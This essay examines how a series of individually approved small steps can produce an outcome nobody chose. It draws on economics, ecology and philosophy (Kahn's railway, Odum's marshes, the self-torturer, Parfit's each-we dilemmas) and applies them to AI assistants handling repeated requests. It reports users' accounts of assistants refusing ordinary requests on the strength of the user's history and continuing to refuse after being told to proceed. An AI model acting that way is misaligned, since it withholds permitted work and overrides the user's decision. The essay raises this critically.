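# How a series of approved requests can lead to an outcome nobody chose

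## The problem and a simple example

People sometimes make a series of choices, each for a good reason, and arrive at an outcome they would have rejected if offered it at the start. Economists, philosophers and ecologists have studied such cases since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in markets, land use and thought experiments about a single chooser. The same problem can now arise when people give AI assistants long jobs as a series of small requests, often reviewing each result before making the next request.

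### Fifty cuts of 2 percent

Suppose a user has a 10,000-word report and asks an assistant to trim it by 2 percent. The assistant removes 200 words. The user compares the new draft with the old one, finds it a little tighter, approves it and asks for the same again, until the assistant has made fifty cuts. Each cut removes 2 percent of what remains, so the second removes 196 words, and after *n* cuts the report has 10,000 × 0.98ⁿ words.

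| Cuts so far | Words left | Loss against the previous draft | Loss against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 8,171 | 2% | 18% |
| 25 | 6,035 | 2% | 40% |
| 35 | 4,931 | 2% | 51% |
| 50 | 3,642 | 2% | 64% |

The user approved every cut but never chose to lose 64 percent of the report. This is a problem only if the user would have refused a 3,642-word version had the assistant proposed it at the start, and the table doesn't show whether they would have.

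A *step* is one request and what the assistant does in response. The fifty steps and the short report they lead to make up a *trajectory*. The user in the example relies on *per-step approval*, judging each request or action alone against the state just before it. The user's *baseline*, the state from which someone measures change, is therefore the previous draft.

Each time the user approves a draft, that draft becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so the fiftieth cut looks like 2 percent, just as the first did. If the user had compared each draft with the original, they would have seen nearly a fifth of the report gone after ten cuts. The request also has an unstated baseline. If the user had meant 2 percent of the original each time, the assistant would have removed 200 words at every step, and the fiftieth cut would have left an empty page.

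The order of the cuts doesn't affect the final word count, but it can greatly change the final text. If one user's early cuts remove the examples and another's remove the caveats, each later cut starts from what is left, and a caveat that made sense only beside its example may go next. Two people with identical tastes can finish with quite different reports of the same length. This is called *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier steps as well as on present preferences. At the fortieth step, the user is choosing among drafts that the assistant can make from the thirty-ninth, and none of them will include a paragraph cut at the fourth step unless someone goes back to retrieve it.

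Some repeated requests eventually stop changing the text much. If the user had asked fifty times for a better draft instead of a shorter one, the text might well have stabilized. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) treats repeated AI revision as a process that maps each version of a document to the next. It describes drafts approaching a stable form where the model changes little except punctuation, hyphens and minor phrasing. A text repeatedly cut by 2 percent has no stable form short of zero words, so the user or the assistant has to decide when to stop.

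### Kahn's railway

The economist Alfred Kahn named the general pattern in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example came from Ithaca, New York, where he taught at Cornell University. The town's passenger trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only transport that ran reliably in all weather. People drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good and took the train only in bad weather. Fares did not bring in enough to keep the service going, and commuters were dismayed when the railway closed the line, in May 1959 according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

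Kahn traced this to a mismatch in the size of the decisions. Travellers decided one trip at a time, and no single trip could determine whether the line survived, but the railway made one permanent decision based on all the trips together. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, he imagines a hundred consumers who each choose some option x, and a market that responds with one large decision X, equal to a hundred x's. It does not follow that those hundred people would have voted for X if asked. Kahn argued that consumers who can make only the small decisions can end up worse off because of the large one. Elsewhere, he added that each time people choose one option over another, they also cast a small vote for abolishing the other, while assuming it will still be there next time.

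Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask all the residents what they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. To the extent that the pledges exceeded what residents had spent on fares, he counted the closure as a market failure. He put the question to himself and found that he would have pledged more than he had spent. One person's answer is thin evidence about a whole town, and pledges could exceed the old fares and still fall short of what the trains cost to run. Ithaca is therefore a good illustration of the mechanism, but much weaker evidence that the residents lost something they would have paid to keep.

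An Ithaca traveller who foresaw the railway's closure could do almost nothing about it alone, whereas the user with the trimmed report made all fifty choices, had the authority to stop at any of them, and could have opened the original at any time. In both cases, though, nobody asked the people affected whether they wanted the overall result.

### From railways to marshes

Sixteen years after Kahn's essay, the ecologist Odum took up the phrase in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He pointed to the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of their marshland between 1950 and 1970. Nobody planned the loss, which happened as people converted hundreds of small tracts through separate decisions. He described the same pattern in the Florida Everglades, where developers and officials added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and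 wells for Miami one at a time, and the national park ended up with less water, worse droughts and hotter fires. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to preserve the marshes, but he cited no survey, so the claim that nobody wanted this outcome is again an informed guess.

Better measurements exist for Louisiana. *Reversing wetland death from 35,000 cuts* (Turner and McClenachan, 2018) counts 76,247 oil and gas wells for which the state issued permits in fourteen coastal parishes from 1900 to 2017, 35,163 of them on land. Companies dredged canals to reach wells in wetlands, with an average of about 1.6 hectares of canal per permit, so an official reviewing one application would have seen roughly that much damage.

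The canals did more harm than their own area suggests. Dredging crews piled the spoil in long banks beside the canals, and the banks blocked water from flowing across and beneath the marsh, which waterlogged some soils and dried out others. Turner and McClenachan compared map squares with many canals to squares with few, and estimate that the coast lost 4.6 times as much land indirectly as it lost to the canals themselves. The estimate rests on a correlation, though the timing fits (land loss peaked about six years after the permits did) and the physical mechanism is well understood. If it is right, even an official who had kept a perfect running total of canal area would have missed most of the loss. Adding up the steps is enough for a word count, but not when each step has effects that nobody includes in the total.

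Small steps don't always cause most of the harm. *Estimating Fish Exploitation and Aquatic Habitat Loss across Diffuse Inland Recreational Fisheries* found that projects affecting less than a hectare of aquatic habitat each accounted for more than 75 percent of all projects but barely 10 percent of the predicted damage. When a few large steps cause most of the harm, judging each step separately catches most of it.

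Odum wanted stronger decision-makers at the higher levels of government and more scientists who study whole systems. He was pessimistic about getting either, since a politician finds it far easier to rule on one tract of land than to defend a regional plan. The law has moved somewhat in his direction. According to *Managing the effects of multiple stressors on wildlife populations in their ecosystems*, legislation since the 1970s has created duties to assess cumulative effects, and planners of major activities in the EU, the US, the UK and Canada must now consider them.

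A blunter remedy is to measure every request against a fixed baseline. In 2010 Australia's Northern Territory Government issued guidelines under which landholders may clear no more than 20 percent of the Daly river catchment in total. They had cleared only 5.4 percent when *Uncertainties around the Implementation of a Clearing-Control Policy in a Unique Catchment* described the scheme. Under such a cap, a small and otherwise harmless application can fail solely because of earlier clearings. The same cap on the 10,000-word report would have allowed eleven cuts and blocked the twelfth.

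### Four causes

Philosophers use the term *dynamic choice problem* for a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seemed to serve them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes several ways this can happen to one person. Groups can reach a similar result in other ways. There are four causes to distinguish.

- One person's preferences may not fit together. Someone can prefer each next state to the present one and still prefer the first state to the last, like the self-torturer of a well-known thought experiment, who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current and ends up in agony.
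- Many people's requests may interact, as the Ithaca travellers' trips did, and in the cases called each-we dilemmas all do worse because each does what is better for himself or herself. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies to the use of AI an older argument by the economist Thomas Schelling, that large collective patterns emerge from local individual choices.
- One step may make the next likelier, because the person has got used to saying yes or because the last approval has become the standard for the next. Slippery-slope arguments depend on this happening, and how often it happens is a factual matter.
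- Early steps may make later alternatives costly, so that a person who would now prefer another path can no longer easily take it. When leaving costs more than any single chooser will pay, the result is lock-in.

The causes can combine, and they call for different remedies. The user with the report may have lost count of the cuts, in which case seeing the total would solve the problem. A user who prefers each new draft to the one before it can know the total and still want the next cut. A traveller in Ithaca could have known how close the line was to closing and still been unable to save it by buying a ticket.

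### The question for assistants

The assistant in the example neither disobeys nor makes mistakes, so the case differs from a more familiar problem with long jobs. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 language models chains of editing tasks. Each edit was paired with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would return the original document. After twenty interactions, even the three strongest models had corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average. More capable models can reduce that figure, but they would not help with the report, because a flawless assistant would still trim it to exactly 3,642 words.

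The user with the report would also gladly explain what it is for. This differs from cases where someone conceals a harmful goal by deliberately splitting the task into parts that look harmless.

So an honest user and an obedient, competent assistant can still end up with an outcome the user would have refused. Should the assistant consider where the whole series of requests is leading, or only judge each request as it comes?

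Approvals can be weaker evidence of what a user wants than they look. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful with an AI agent's permission prompts, clicking through familiar ones and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision for them in future. If that is right, fifty approvals are poor evidence that the user wants the outcome they lead to.

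But an assistant that draws conclusions from a user's history can also be wrong, and irritating. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) relates a Chinese-language account in which an assistant mistook a user's continuing requests for a sign of procrastination and declined to help any further. In another account, a system cited a remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request, and kept treating the remark as relevant after the user asked it to proceed. These are users' own reports, so they don't establish how common such behaviour is, but they illustrate how monitoring a series of requests can go wrong. A user who had wanted a 3,600-word report all along, and liked cutting it down gradually, would be right to resent a refusal at the twelfth cut.

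Instead of staying silent or refusing, the assistant could mention after the tenth cut that the report is now 18 percent shorter than the original and ask whether to carry on. A *checkpoint* is a point where the assistant asks the person to approve the overall direction of the changes, and not only the next step. Checkpoints take attention, and people may get used to clicking through them without thinking. Whether they are worth having depends on how often honest users drift to outcomes they would have refused, whether those users notice without help, and whether an assistant can tell drift from a change of mind.

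## One person's series of choices

The user who cut a report fifty times may just have lost count. Philosophers have given more attention to a stranger case, in which a person never loses count, understands every option and takes the one he prefers at each step, but still ends up with a result he would rather undo. More information about each step wouldn't help him. He needs a rule for when to stop, and philosophers disagree about what that rule should be.

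### A loop of three trades

A person's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Alex whose preferences are not transitive. He prefers computer B to C and A to B, but he prefers C to A. This is a *preference loop*, a chain in which each item is preferred to the one before it, but the first is preferred to the last.

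Alex owns computer C and has $100, and he will pay a dollar to swap a computer for one he prefers. A trader offers him B in exchange for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar, and finally C for A and a dollar. Alex wants each trade, so he accepts all three and ends up with C again and $97. The trader can repeat the cycle until Alex runs out of money, which is why philosophers call this a *money pump*. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed it in 1955 as an argument that looped preferences are irrational.

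Ordinary preferences can form a loop. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, Jay can take a stimulating job that pays badly, a fairly stimulating one that pays decently, or a dull one that pays very well. He prefers the stimulating job to the fairly stimulating one, and the fairly stimulating one to the dull one, because each time the difference in pay is too small to give up more interesting work for. But he prefers the dull job to the stimulating one, because the two small differences in pay add up to one he cares about.

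### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Warren Quinn, 1990) extends this structure to a thousand steps. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try all the settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up by one setting. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but settings far apart feel different, and the highest ones are excruciating.

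In the first week he compares setting 0 with setting 1. They feel the same and setting 1 comes with $10,000, so he prefers setting 1. The same reasoning applies at setting 1, at setting 2 and at every setting up to 999. If his preferences were transitive, he would also have to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0, and he doesn't. After a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, he would have $10 million and would gladly hand it all back to be free of the pain. His preferences run

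0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0,

where "<" means that he likes the item on the right better.

Quinn ruled out weakness of will, lack of foresight and changing tastes as explanations for the self-torturer's choices. He also didn't think it helped to demand that the man acquire more consistent preferences, since the puzzle is how to act on the ones he has. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer in some way. For example, one more bite of food is pleasant and doesn't visibly change anyone's figure, but a great many bites together do.

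In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) describe an amnesiac who receives the same offers as the self-torturer but forgets each one, blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. If both men make the same choices and end up in agony, the amnesiac looks unlucky but the self-torturer looks irrational. Suppose the self-torturer has a helper who turns the dial whenever he asks. A helper who knows only about the current day's request is in the amnesiac's position and can find no reason to object on any day of the nineteen years.

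Each choice may also add only a risk of harm. Tenenbaum and Raffman suppose that every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each decision to smoke is then identical to the last, so whatever justifies one cigarette seems to justify the next. But the total risk grows with each one. If each step in a series had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 percent after a hundred steps and 63 percent after a thousand.

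### Two holidays and a painting course

People can also go wrong without any loop in their preferences. The Encyclopedia's Kay can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting, and she doesn't think either is better. She doesn't think they are equally good, either. If they were, a small improvement to one of them would settle the matter. But a seven-day holiday is better than a six-day one, and Kay still doesn't think it better than the course. Options like the holiday and the course are *incomparable*, at least in the sense that she can't place them on one scale. (The Encyclopedia's term is "incommensurable", which leaves room for rougher kinds of comparison.)

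Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday and someone suggests swapping it for the painting course. She can reasonably agree, because the course is no worse. A week later someone suggests swapping the course for a six-day holiday, and she can reasonably agree again. Both swaps were permissible, but Kay now has the holiday she started with, less a day, which is strictly worse.

In an example from the philosopher John Broome, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incomparable, Abraham can defend both setting out for the mountain and turning back when he reaches the foot of it. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so he would have done better to stay at home.

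A helper would have approved both of Kay's swaps if it had applied the seemingly safe standard of "no worse than what you have now" to each one. To catch the loss, the helper would have had to remember the seven-day booking, because comparing a six-day holiday with a painting course doesn't reveal it.

### Whether there is a best place to stop

Defenders of standard decision theory reply that the self-torturer is wrong about his own interests. They argue that at some setting, which they call the optimum, the harm to him from one more increase in pain outweighs the benefit of another $10,000. A rational person would stop there, and their preferences would not form a loop.

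Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, attacked the assumption that neighbouring settings are all the same to the self-torturer. As Tenenbaum and Raffman recount the argument, he first has a trial period in which he experiences the settings in various orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He describes the two ends of the scale quite differently, so there must be neighbouring settings for which he uses these descriptions at different rates. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. This is evidence that the higher setting hurts more, even if he can't feel the difference on any one occasion, and he ought to count the expected pain against the higher setting.

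Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out the reply by comparing pain with pollution. A little pollution can be worth what a society gets in return and a great deal isn't, so economists look for the level at which one more unit starts to cost more than it brings in. An invented formula shows how this would work for the self-torturer. Let the money he has at setting *n* be worth 20√*n* to him, so that each payment adds less than the one before, and let the pain cost him *n*, so that every increase costs 1. The value of stopping at setting *n* is then

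V(n) = 20√n − n.

Its slope is 10/√*n* − 1, which is positive below setting 100, zero at 100 and negative above it.

| Setting *n* | V(*n*) | Change from moving up once more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +19 |
| 25 | 75 | +0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | −0.0025 |
| 225 | 75 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 900 | −300 | −0.67 |
| 1,000 | −368 | none possible |

He should stop at setting 100, with $1 million. But the next step leaves him worse off by only about 0.0025, one forty-thousandth of what he has gained, so he could easily miss the loss.

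Suppose the helper checks every step and objects only to a loss greater than 0.5, which is less than 3 percent of what the first step gained. The helper has no reason to object before setting 400. By then the self-torturer has taken 300 losing steps and lost everything he gained in the first hundred steps. A helper who could detect losses above 0.1 would have stopped him at setting 123, with a value of 98.8. One who could detect only losses above 0.7 would never have stopped him, because no single step loses that much, and he would have ended with a value of −368. Smaller steps would make any check of this kind less effective, because each loss would shrink while the total stayed the same.

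It may seem hard to believe that setting 100 is right and setting 101 is wrong. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, responds by comparing the device to a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet ten thousand grains make a heap and five don't. This is a *sorites series*, a chain of steps that each seem too small to matter, though its two ends plainly differ. On most theories of vagueness, the claim that one grain never matters fails somewhere in the series, even if nobody can say where. Elson thinks the claim that it is always worth moving up fails in the same way. There is a zone around the peak where it is unclear whether another step would help, and a rational person may stop anywhere in it.

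The formula gives some support to this relaxed attitude, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. Every setting from 47 to 173 has a value of at least 90. A self-torturer who stops fifty settings before or after the peak loses less than a tenth of the gain, so having no stopping point is a far greater danger than choosing a slightly wrong one.

But the formula assumes that steps too small to feel still make a person worse off, which Quinn's defenders dispute. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and not about the words he would use on other occasions. Elson concedes the difficulty, since pain is bad because of how it feels, and he thinks nobody has fully solved it. The formula is also hard to apply to the smoker. If every cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, the balance between them never changes, and standard theory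 seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. Yet Tenenbaum and Raffman find it perfectly rational to smoke a few and then quit. So the optimum reply works well where gains shrink or losses grow along the way, as they probably do when someone keeps shortening a report, but less well where every step looks exactly like the last.

### Two tests for a stopping rule

Someone who believes there is an optimal stopping point still needs a way to act on that belief. Budolfson describes two difficulties that are useful for testing any rule about when to stop.

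In one, a technician starts the device at exactly the optimum, makes sure the person knows this, and makes a one-time offer of $10,000 to move up one setting. Moving up makes the person worse off by definition, but the harm seems insignificant and the money is significant. Accepting seems reasonable, and if it is, knowing where the optimum lies isn't enough to explain why the self-torturer should stop there. Budolfson notes that a critic can raise the same problem for any single stopping point that a theory recommends, including one the person chose in advance.

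The other difficulty is finding the optimum. The self-torturer can sample every setting before he starts, but a sample doesn't show him what it is like to live with that much pain, or to have that much money while living with it. Budolfson thinks that nobody at setting 0 could know whether setting 15 is close to the optimum, and that people learn where it is only gradually, by going up. Advice to stop near the optimum is therefore hard to follow, even if it is sound.

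### Plans and resolutions

Quinn proposed choosing a reasonable stopping point at the start and keeping to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that the prospect of regret gives a reason to keep to it. Suppose the self-torturer has planned to stop at setting 25, gets there and would like to go on. If he abandons the plan merely because he prefers setting 26, he will have the same reason to go on at 26, and he can expect to continue to the last setting and regret it. Planning would also help Kay. Once she has booked the seven-day holiday, she keeps it because the painting course gives her no reason to change, so she never gets the offer of the six-day holiday.

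Bratman's argument depends on the prediction that one departure from the plan will lead to the rest. Tenenbaum and Raffman question this. They ask why a rational person, who knows that setting 1,000 is unacceptable, shouldn't stop at 26 and be $10,000 richer, with pain he can't tell from the pain he planned for. The prediction will be true of some people and false of others.

Portmore (2018), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, tries to defend the plan without the prediction. His character Quintin has reached setting 50 and has resolved to go no further, knowing that he would be tempted. Quintin could move to 51 by accident, but he can't choose an accident. Or he could reopen the question because he wants another $10,000, but he made the resolution to withstand that desire. Portmore argues that giving in to it would mean failing to respond properly to his reasons. Since nobody can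 be obligated to respond badly to reasons, it can't be true that Quintin ought to move up, even though he would prefer the result.

Portmore allows the self-torturer to start with only a vague intention to stop in good time. But he must make a firm resolution before he reaches the point where going on without one risks taking him past every acceptable setting. This lets Portmore deal with a case from White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015). Moros never makes a plan, assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, and ends up at the last setting. A rule against breaking plans can't explain his mistake, because he had no plan to break. On Portmore's account, he went wrong by carrying on after he ought to have made a resolution.

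White's own rule covers people who never plan. It lets the self-torturer move up only if the move could have been part of a plan that would have been rational to adopt at the start. Portmore objects that a plan nobody made seems irrelevant to a person who cares only about money and pain. Still, a helper can easily ask whether this person would have agreed at the start to a plan that included this step.

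A single offer at the optimum is not much of a problem for planners. The person has only one choice to make, so he has nothing to plan for and can take the money. If he had already resolved to stop and then learned that only one more offer was coming, Portmore could presumably say that something relevant had changed.

Finding the optimum is much harder for them, because a plan made at setting 0 is largely a guess. Budolfson grants that Bratman's version handles this better than a rigid one, since a person who finds the pain milder than he feared can revise his plan without expecting to regret it. Portmore takes no position on how to pick the stopping point. He requires only that it be better than both staying at 0 and going to 1,000. On the formula above, a plan to stop at setting 350 qualifies, with a value of about 24, even though the self-torturer has lost three quarters of his gain by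 then.

A helper who followed the planning rule would ask for a limit early, record it and stop when the person reached it. Homer's Odysseus asked more than this of his crew when he told them to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing, and to resist his attempts to get free. Few people give an assistant such instructions, and without them an assistant would often be wrong to refuse to go past an old limit.

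Portmore discusses Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who books a yoga retreat for her spring break, expecting that she will later want to spend the time on her dissertation. When the break comes, she does want to work on it. If she now thinks the dissertation matters more than the retreat, she has changed her mind and can cancel. But if she booked the retreat to avoid burning out, and still thinks that matters more than a week's extra work, then nothing relevant has changed and she should go. A helper could use the same distinction when a user who said "no shorter than 6,000 words" asks for another cut at 6,000. If the publisher has lowered the word limit, the helper can cut. If the user still wants whatever the 6,000-word minimum was meant to protect, the helper has good reason to mention the minimum before cutting further.

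### Enough steps, but no particular ones

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the search for a correct stopping point is a mistake, because most human projects don't have one. Their example is writing a book, which requires enough hours of work but doesn't depend on any particular hour. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. This is true of every article, but a writer who always reads one more never finishes.

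They conclude that a vague project brings one requirement and many permissions. The writer must do enough, over the whole period, to produce an acceptable book. At most moments she is permitted to work on it even if reading the newspaper would be better at that moment. She can therefore fail over a year without acting irrationally on any day. The self-torturer has two such projects, making money and living relatively free of pain. In the later stages he is permitted to refuse an offer, and he must use that permission in time.

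The single-offer case is designed to fit this view. Their character Barry has chronic back pain at a level he might have reached on the device. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he can trust them not to offer another. He should accept, because his project of avoiding pain gives him no permission to refuse a single offer. A self-torturer in the same pain, facing an equally small increase, may refuse because more offers will follow.

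Budolfson's doubts about locating the peak also matter much less, because the self-torturer needs only an acceptable setting. To explain how he knows when to stop, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare him to someone who breaks off from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never matters, and the person simply stops with enough time left to finish. That seems too optimistic, since people also browse until it's too late. The comparison explains what success would be but doesn't help anyone achieve it. Portmore objects that the view leaves open whether the self-torturer may move up this week, which was Quinn's question.

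It's also doubtful that the self-torturer's aims are vague in the required way. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the interest in avoiding pain is graded, because less pain is always better and there is no blurred line between success and failure. Elson draws a similar distinction with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. In Elson's precise version, the cairn needs fifteen stones and each takes half an hour to move. With ten hours of daylight, the shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. Once it's too late to finish, he may as well keep watching, because a partial cairn is worth nothing to him. The self-torturer has no such excuse for continuing past his optimum, since every further step makes him worse off.

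A user who asks for repeated cuts may be in either position. A report that has to fit a 5,000-word limit is like the cairn, and the assistant can track how many words are left to cut. A report that the user merely wants "tighter" is like the device, because cuts improve it up to some point and then make it worse. The assistant would have to know which kind of aim the user had.

This rule is the hardest one to follow for a helper who looks only at the next step, because if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, there may be no wrong step to find. The helper would have to know what the project was for and judge whether enough of it could still be achieved. It would also have to accept the person's decision to stop at any reasonable point, without asking them to justify refusing this step rather than the one before.

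### Ranking outcomes by category

In her book *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou allows that the self-torturer can rationally prefer each next setting to the present one. But as Budolfson explains her view, people also sort outcomes into categories such as terrible, good and fantastic, which can be ranked even when preferences form a loop. Her rule is that nobody should end up in a lower category than they need to. The self-torturer should therefore stop at a fantastic setting, even though he will always prefer the next one up.

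Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, points out that the rule works only if it applies to the whole series. The categories have vague boundaries, and no single turn of the dial takes the self-torturer from a definitely good outcome to a definitely worse one. If he judged each turn separately by category, he would end up at the highest setting.

Thoma also doubts that categories are necessary. She suggests a rule that uses only preferences, which the political scientist Nicholas Miller introduced for tournaments and voting. An option is *covered* if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. Under the rule, a rational person never ends a series of choices with a covered option. The rule excludes the final outcome of a money pump, which is the original item minus some money, because the original item beats that outcome and does at least as well against everything else. It also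 excludes Kay's six-day holiday, because the seven-day holiday covers it. It would normally exclude an agonizing setting on the device too, since a setting with little pain and a fair amount of money beats the agonizing one and doesn't lose to any option that the agonizing one beats. Like Andreou's rule, this one sometimes requires a person to turn down the option he prefers at a particular step.

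Andreou's rule permits either answer to the single offer at the optimum, because both settings count as fantastic. Budolfson asks her why it would be rational to prefer the higher setting while knowing it is worse. She might say that a significant gain always justifies an insignificant loss, but that principle would justify every step to setting 1,000. She has to rely on the category rule to stop the series before then.

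The category rule has an advantage when nobody knows where the peak is, because a range is easier to hit than a point. If "fantastic" means a value of 90 or more, the self-torturer can stop anywhere from setting 47 to setting 173. Budolfson objects that a person on the way up can't know he has entered the range, and that stopping at its lower end would be a mistake. By the formula, however, someone who stops at 47 gives up only about a tenth of the possible gain, while someone who waits to be certain may lose much more.

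This rule would change what a helper asks the user. The user with the report might say yes fifty times if asked whether the latest draft is better than the previous one. The helper could instead ask every so often whether the draft is excellent, adequate or poor for its purpose. It would be sensible to ask the user near the start to describe an excellent report, before they have got used to shorter ones.

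### Going on until the loss shows

Budolfson himself advises moving up until you can tell that you have passed the optimum, and then stopping. He compares the self-torturer to a player in a guessing game. Someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. On each day *n*, the player can leave with his winnings or stay. If he stays, he wins $10,000 when the number is greater than *n* and loses $100 when it isn't. He can't work out the best day to leave, so he should stay until he loses, then leave.

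The advice suits the game because the first loss is obvious and is only $100. The self-torturer's first losses are too small to notice. If he can detect only single-step losses greater than 0.5, he will follow Budolfson's advice to about setting 400 and end up no better off than when he started.

He can do much better without sharper senses. Quinn's conditions allow him to compare all the settings every week, so he can compare the present one with the best he remembers instead of the previous one. By setting 115 he is 0.5 below the peak. If he can notice a difference of that size between settings far apart, he can stop there and keep more than 99 percent of the gain. If he compared only with setting 0, he would notice too late, because he remains better off than at the start until setting 400.

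A helper who edits documents can make this kind of comparison easy by keeping every draft and occasionally putting the user's favourite beside the latest. With saved drafts, a user who goes ten cuts past the best version can also see that the text has got worse and go back. Quinn's device doesn't allow this, so the self-torturer has to live with any setting he reaches, even if reaching it is how he learns that he has gone too far.

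## Requests from many people

Unlike the self-torturer, who could have stopped turning his dial, no single passenger could have saved the Ithaca railway. Users of AI assistants are in the same position as the passengers when their requests draw on something they share, such as a road, a job market or a colleague's time. Each user may know exactly what the requests will lead to and still have good reason to make the next one.

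### Better for each, worse for all

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) collected many cases of this kind. In one, commuters from a suburb can drive or take the bus. Each gets to work faster by driving, whatever the others do. But traffic slows buses as much as cars, and if everyone drives, they all arrive later than if everyone had taken the bus. In another, each fisherman on a lake can feed his children slightly better by not limiting his catch. But if none of them limits it, the stock collapses and all the children go hungry.

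Parfit calls such cases *each-we dilemmas*. A theory about how to act produces one when each person does better, by the theory's own standard, by following it, but they all do worse if everyone follows it. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each serves ten years. If both stay silent, each serves two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves twelve. Confessing saves a suspect two years whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years instead of two.

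This problem can arise even when nobody is selfish. Parfit imagines that the suspects' lawyers make the choice. A loyal lawyer has his client confess, and when both lawyers are loyal, each client gets ten years. Similarly, if each of two parents protects their own child from a harm when they could have protected the other's child from a greater one, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit traces the problem to giving some people priority. It arises whether that priority goes to oneself, a child or a client, so an assistant that puts its own user first is in the same position as the lawyers.

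### A thousand users

Suppose 1,000 people in a town use the same assistant, and each can ask it to hold a restaurant table in case they feel like going out. The request is worth 1 to the person who makes it. It also makes tables slightly harder to get, which leaves every user 0.002 worse off, including the one who asked. Asking therefore gives a user a net gain of 1 − 0.002 = 0.998, however many others ask. If *n* people ask, each of them ends up with 1 − 0.002*n*, and each person who didn't ask ends up with −0.002*n*.

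| Users who ask | Each asker ends with | Everyone else ends with | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | −0.002 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −100 |
| 500 | 0 | −1 | −500 |
| 1,000 | −1 | – | −1,000 |

An assistant that serves every user faithfully will grant all 1,000 requests and leave every user at −1, even though it understands correctly what each of them wants. Showing a user the whole table wouldn't help, because someone who knows that the other 999 will ask gets −1 by asking and −1.998 by not asking.

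Partial restraint doesn't help much. Parfit pointed out that in such cases a minimum number of people must hold back before they do better than if nobody had. Here that number is 501. Each of them then ends up with −0.998 instead of −1, while each of the 499 who still ask ends up with 0.002. Those who held back have gained almost nothing and have good reason to resent the rest.

Parfit divided the remedies into political ones, which change the situation, and psychological ones, which change people. A town could ban speculative bookings, or charge a fee above 0.998 so that nobody would want to make one. People could become more altruistic, or less willing to benefit from other people's restraint without holding back themselves. They could also each promise to hold back if everyone else does. All 1,000 users would prefer that agreement, since each would get 0 instead of −1, but Parfit thought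 that large groups would rarely reach unanimity. An assistant that already talks to all 1,000 could at least ask them whether they would agree. A checkpoint would have to work like that here, because a user who is asked alone whether they are happy with the overall direction can't do anything useful with the answer.

### The harmless torturers

A loss of 0.002 may be too small for anyone to notice, and people who cause such losses often think they do no harm. Parfit tested this idea with a story about 1,000 torturers and 1,000 victims. In what he calls the bad old days, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but by the end of the day he was in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch on all 1,000 machines once. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer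 makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

This is the self-torturer's device, but a different person turns the dial each time. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong, and offered two explanations of why they hadn't. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the suffering of 1,000 people, and together these amounts equal the suffering he used to inflict on one person.

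Parfit believed this himself but preferred not to rely on it because of another case, in which only one torturer comes to work one morning and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He presses his button once, with the same effect as any single press on a normal day, yet many people think he does nothing wrong. Parfit's other explanation avoids this difficulty by considering what the torturers do together. Each acts wrongly because he knows that he belongs to a group whose acts together cause great suffering.

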